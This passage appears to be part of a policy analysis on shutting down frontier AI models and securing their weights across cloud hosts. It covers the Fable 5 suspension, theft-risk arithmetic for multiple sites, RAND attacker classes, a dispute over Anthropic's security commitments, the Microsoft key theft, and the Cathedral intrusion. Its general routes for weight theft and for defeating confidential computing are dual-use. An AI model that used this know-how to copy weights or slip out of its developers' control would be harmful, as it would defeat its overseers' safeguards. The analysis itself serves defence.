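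If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would therefore lose rent and its income from selling Claude on Bedrock, and its investment in Anthropic would fall in value. Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic as a shareholder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A cloud provider that wanted Anthropic to stop a model would have to rely on persuasion, its contracts or its control of the machines.

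SpaceX depends on Anthropic even more directly. Nearly a third of its third-quarter 2026 revenue came from Anthropic, according to 观点网's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), and Anthropic's rent was due to rise from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month in December. At the higher rate, SpaceX would lose about $100 million for each day without Anthropic unless it found another tenant. When Anthropic's executives reportedly told analysts that the contract would not run past mid-2027, Musk replied that he would be happy to take all the computing back. He may have been bargaining, but chips have been scarce enough that SpaceX could perhaps find other customers.

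Developers have large fixed costs too. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing documents seen by Reuters, that Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the next ten years, an average of about $140 million a day. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such promise and can leave at any time. A developer that withdraws its best-selling model still has to pay for the chips, although it can use them for other models or for training.

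Cloud companies also have incentives to cut off access. A company that ignores sanctions or an export order risks heavy penalties. If a model caused a disaster after its host had received warnings, the host could expect lawsuits, and cautious customers such as banks might leave. AWS acted against Parler, and Microsoft against Unit 8200, under public pressure and without a government order. Microsoft also faced pressure from its own employees. But both customers were small for companies of that size, so these cases are weak evidence that a cloud would cut off a developer that brings in billions.

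Amazon's conduct in June 2026 is better evidence. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and still took its concerns about Fable 5 to the White House. Its motives are uncertain, because it also sells models that compete with Claude, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request. There is no sign that Amazon withdrew Fable 5 from Bedrock when it found the problem. AWS removed the model the next day, at Anthropic's request and after the government's order. An investor with doubts about a model may find it easier to report them than to withdraw the model.

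A rough calculation shows how liability affects a developer's decision to stop a model. Suppose that stopping it for a week costs the developer $1 billion and its customers another $1 billion. Leaving it running risks a disaster costing $200 billion, of which the developer would bear $20 billion through lawsuits and lost business. A developer that considers only its own money stops the model when the chance of disaster exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Counting everybody's costs, stopping is worthwhile above 2/200, or 1%. Between 1% and 5%, the developer keeps running a model that it ought to stop. If the law made it pay $100 billion, its threshold would fall to 1%, but few companies could pay that much, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has less reason to care how much it would owe.

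Now suppose that many more services come to depend on the model, and a week's stop costs customers $10 billion. Counting everybody's costs, the threshold rises to 11/200, or 5.5%. Even a developer or regulator acting purely in the public interest should then wait for stronger evidence of danger, and may wait too long. These figures are invented, but in general, greater dependence raises the threshold. Stopping a dangerous model costs less when banks and hospitals keep a working substitute, which financial supervisors want for other reasons.

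The Fable 5 shutdown was near the least disruptive end of this range. The model had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) found widespread frustration, and some of the affected companies work in cybersecurity and might have used the model for defence. Officials might be more reluctant to shut down a model that had been handling hospital records or bank payments for a year.

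### Copies beyond reach

All these powers act on a service, an account or a building, so none of them can recall weights that somebody else already has. When a developer publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, it can later stop offering the download, but people who already have the weights need nothing more from it. Neither does a thief with a stolen copy. A regulator can fine the developer or forbid further distribution, but neither measure stops the copies already in use.

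The owner of a data centre could still switch off machines running such a copy if it knew which ones they were, but the copy might be on the user's own hardware. Courts and police can act against identifiable people in their own country, but that takes longer than cancelling a key.

Cutting off a model also accomplishes less when copies of a close substitute are available elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is known for publishing its models' weights. The June order cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable 5 but had no effect on Kimi. Cutting off access would accomplish much more if the model had abilities that no other model had and its weights had not been copied elsewhere.

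Revoking access also does not undo what the model has already produced. A customer who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw on 10 June still knew about it on 13 June.

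## Does keeping model weights on more clouds make theft likelier?

A developer can't stop a stolen copy of its model by cutting off access, so it has to prevent the theft itself. Backups protect the weights from accidents such as a fire in the one building that holds them, but they also make theft harder to prevent. If a developer keeps copies on four clouds, it loses the weights only if all four are lost, but a thief has four places to try and needs to succeed at only one.

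A developer can restore lost weights from a copy at another site, but it can't undo a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted the weights online within days. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have come from people who already had a legitimate copy, rather than from a break-in at a cloud.

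### A 2% risk at each site

Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a theft in any year, and the sites are independent. Four sites all get through the year safely with probability 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 7.8%. With n sites and a yearly chance p at each, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The last column of the table assumes that each site also has a 2% yearly chance of losing its copy.

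| Sites | At least one theft | Every copy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1 in 6 million |
| 10 | 18.3% | Practically never |

A second copy doubles the risk of theft but makes total loss 50 times less likely, so it is worthwhile. By the fourth copy, total loss is already so unlikely that another copy mainly adds to the risk of theft.

The percentages are invented, and real sites aren't equally secure. If three well-guarded sites each have a 0.5% risk and a fourth has 5%, the total risk of theft is about 6.4%. Dropping the weak site lowers it to 1.5%. A developer choosing hosts should therefore worry more about the least secure host than about the number of hosts.

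The calculation also assumes that each new site attracts as many attackers as the others. If the number of attackers is fixed and each tries only one site, adding sites divides the attacks among them. Each of four equally secure sites would then have a risk of about 0.5%, and the total would stay at 2%. But attackers can look for the weakest site, so a developer shouldn't count on the total staying the same.

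Danielsson and Macrae's argument that a shared provider is a richer target applies only partly to weights. Every copy of a model is complete, so adding a cloud doesn't make the existing ones less attractive to thieves. But a cloud becomes a richer target when several developers use it. Microsoft Foundry sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, so a thief who got far enough into it might steal models from all three.

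Weaknesses that all the sites share limit how much extra sites add to the risk of theft, though they also limit how much extra sites protect against outages. If one stolen password opens all four sites, the extra sites add nothing to the risk from that password. A thief may also get in through the developer's own staff or systems, wherever the copies are. If that risk is 3% a year, the total risk of theft rises from 4.9% with one site to 10.5% with four, which makes theft about twice as likely, rather than the four times it would be without that shared risk.

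### Which thieves can a developer keep out?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each of its five security levels is the protection needed against the matching class:

1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets
3. organised crime groups and hostile insiders
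4. routine operations by capable states
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

The experts largely agreed about what the first three classes could do, but agreed much less about the other two. States keep their best methods secret, so public records of attacks understate what states can do.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. One of the 38 is finding an additional, less secure copy. The table covers several broad kinds of threat from the list. The right-hand column is a judgement about clouds, not a RAND finding.

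| Threat | Would another cloud add to it? |
|---|---|
| Misuse of the developer's own accounts | Little, if those accounts already control every copy |
| A less secure copy | Yes |
| Physical entry to a data centre | Yes, because there are more buildings |
| Bribery, extortion or planted staff | Yes, because the new host has its own employees |
| Compromised suppliers | Yes, although rival clouds share some suppliers |
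| Training an imitation on the model's answers | Hardly, because an ordinary customer account is enough |

The size of model weights, which can run to terabytes, helps defenders. Sending one terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. A server running a language model mostly sends out text, so a low cap on its outgoing bandwidth need not slow its normal work, and it gives security staff time to notice a theft. The developer has to get the cap working on every cloud it uses, and the cap does not prevent physical theft of the hardware.

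### What developers promise about other companies' data centres

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels two to four on RAND's scale, depending on what a model can do. The recommendation is for future models and doesn't show which level the company has reached.

Anthropic has its own scale, and a risk report it published in 2026 covers two of the levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3. The version of its policy in force from May 2025 required a model at ASL-3 to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 was therefore close to RAND's third level, but required less protection against insiders.

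Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He wrote that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Claude ran in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just agreed to host it too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to take the weights, the staff would have physical access to the machines and could alter the records of who had been near them. Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that one of the three companies would decide to attempt such a theft within a year.

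Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, added that the policy did not cover the attack Habryka described, because the May 2025 update excluded "sophisticated insiders". Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft.

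They disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka had assumed that the exclusion covered only Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it also included people at the cloud companies with access to the machines. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the machines, which is much easier to get.

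Anthropic's commitment extended to partners' clouds, but on Karnofsky's reading it did not cover theft ordered by the host's own executives. Such a theft is unlikely because it would be a huge scandal if it came out. Still, each additional host adds to the risk, especially if it builds competing models, as Google and SpaceX do.

Anthropic replaced the disputed policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and still calls it voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). In a July 2026 report on protecting research ideas, RAND suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for its lower levels, but this is a guess about good practice rather than a finding from an inspection.

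Companies can also be wrong about their own protections. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The classifier covered chemical and biological misuse, not theft, but a gap in the protection of weights at a partner's site could be at least as hard to spot.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

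Anyone who has a cloud's signing key can create access tokens that the cloud accepts as genuine. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a Microsoft key from 2016 to read messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*.

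The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate for a company on which so many others depend. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's reasons. Microsoft made a "cascade" of avoidable errors, failed to notice the theft and learned of it from a customer, and lacked protections that other cloud providers had. The board could not establish how the group had obtained the key.

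This is strong evidence that one theft at a provider can expose many customers. If the 22 organisations had run separate email systems, the spies would have needed a separate way into each.

It is weaker evidence that those organisations would have been safer running their own systems. In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in the version of Exchange that customers run themselves, while Microsoft's cloud version was unaffected. Separate machines running the same software had failed together on a much larger scale. This is compatible with Aldasoro and colleagues' finding that cloud use may reduce the cost of ordinary incidents, but that reduction doesn't help a developer much, because a single theft of its weights is already the worst case.

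The board's comparison with other providers matters most for a developer adding clouds, because good security at Amazon does not protect a copy of the weights at Microsoft. However, the comparison is now old, and Robert Joyce, a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he has since seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve.

### The way into Anthropic's business systems

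In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration. Cathedral said the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

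Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and cut off the access the same day. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

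The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Chowdhary notes that Cathedral's report was still a draft and that nobody had independently settled the dispute.

The intrusion supports the claim that every supplier gives attackers another possible way in. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connections to outside applications a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press. But the weak point was office software, which a developer would probably still buy even if it owned all its data centres. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights worked.

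The salaries and private messages the agents found could still help someone planning a theft choose which employee to bribe or deceive, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious threat. But nobody has shown that Cathedral's access brought it closer to the weights.

### Running a model that the host can't read

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a dishonest administrator might copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware.

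The developer sends encrypted weights to the cloud and keeps the key. Before the model starts, the chip produces a signed statement of which software is running in the protected area. The developer's key service checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is the approved version. The cloud's staff can still switch the machine off, but they shouldn't be able to read the weights.

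This would answer much of Habryka's worry, but the developer still has to trust several things:

- The chip maker must have designed the protection properly and kept its own signing keys safe.
- The approved software must not leak the weights, since it handles them in readable form.
- The key service must refuse everyone else, including people using a stolen staff account.
- The hardware must resist anyone who can touch it. In October 2025 university researchers defeated protections of this kind on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the server.

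A host's staff have that kind of access, so confidential computing protects better against a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator than against a host determined to steal.

A key-management service shared by four clouds would be a single point of failure, like an issuer of chip licences. An outage could prevent new copies of the model from starting on any of the clouds, and a break-in could expose the weights on all four.

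Frontier developers have begun to use the technique, but it is unclear how widely. Google announced in 2025 that it would protect Gemini this way on Nvidia machines in customers' own buildings, where Google can't control who enters the room. Anthropic has published a paper on doing something similar for Claude. Habryka wrote in late 2025 that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard practice in data centres, and took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not fully implemented them. Clinton refused to discuss partners, so it is still unclear whether they have.

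### More backups and fewer running copies

Weights are easier to keep secret in one well-guarded place, but a developer that stores copies with several companies can recover more easily if one copy is lost. For backups, a developer can get most of both benefits. A backup only sits in storage, so the developer can encrypt it, keep the key elsewhere, and leave copies on as many clouds as it likes. A thief who takes the file can't use it without the key. The thief could keep it in case someone eventually breaks the encryption, but by then the model may be out of date.

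The developer must then avoid losing the key, because every backup is useless without it. *How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) describes how to split a key among several holders so that, for example, any two of three can rebuild it but one alone learns nothing. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of losing what it holds and a 1% chance per year of having it stolen.

| Who holds the key | Key lost | Key stolen |
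|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Splitting the key makes both accidents rarer, much as Moore and Shannon's relays reduced both kinds of error.

The conflict is harder to avoid for a model that is answering users, because each cloud that runs it needs the weights in usable form. A standby on a second cloud that can take over instantly is therefore another place to steal the weights from, even when it is idle. Confidential computing reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

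A developer could instead keep encrypted weights on the second cloud and release the key only when the first cloud fails. Users would have to wait while the model loads, and the key service would have to run outside the first cloud. Or the developer could keep an older, less dangerous model running on the second cloud. Users would get worse answers during an outage, but a thief who broke into that cloud wouldn't get the developer's most capable model.
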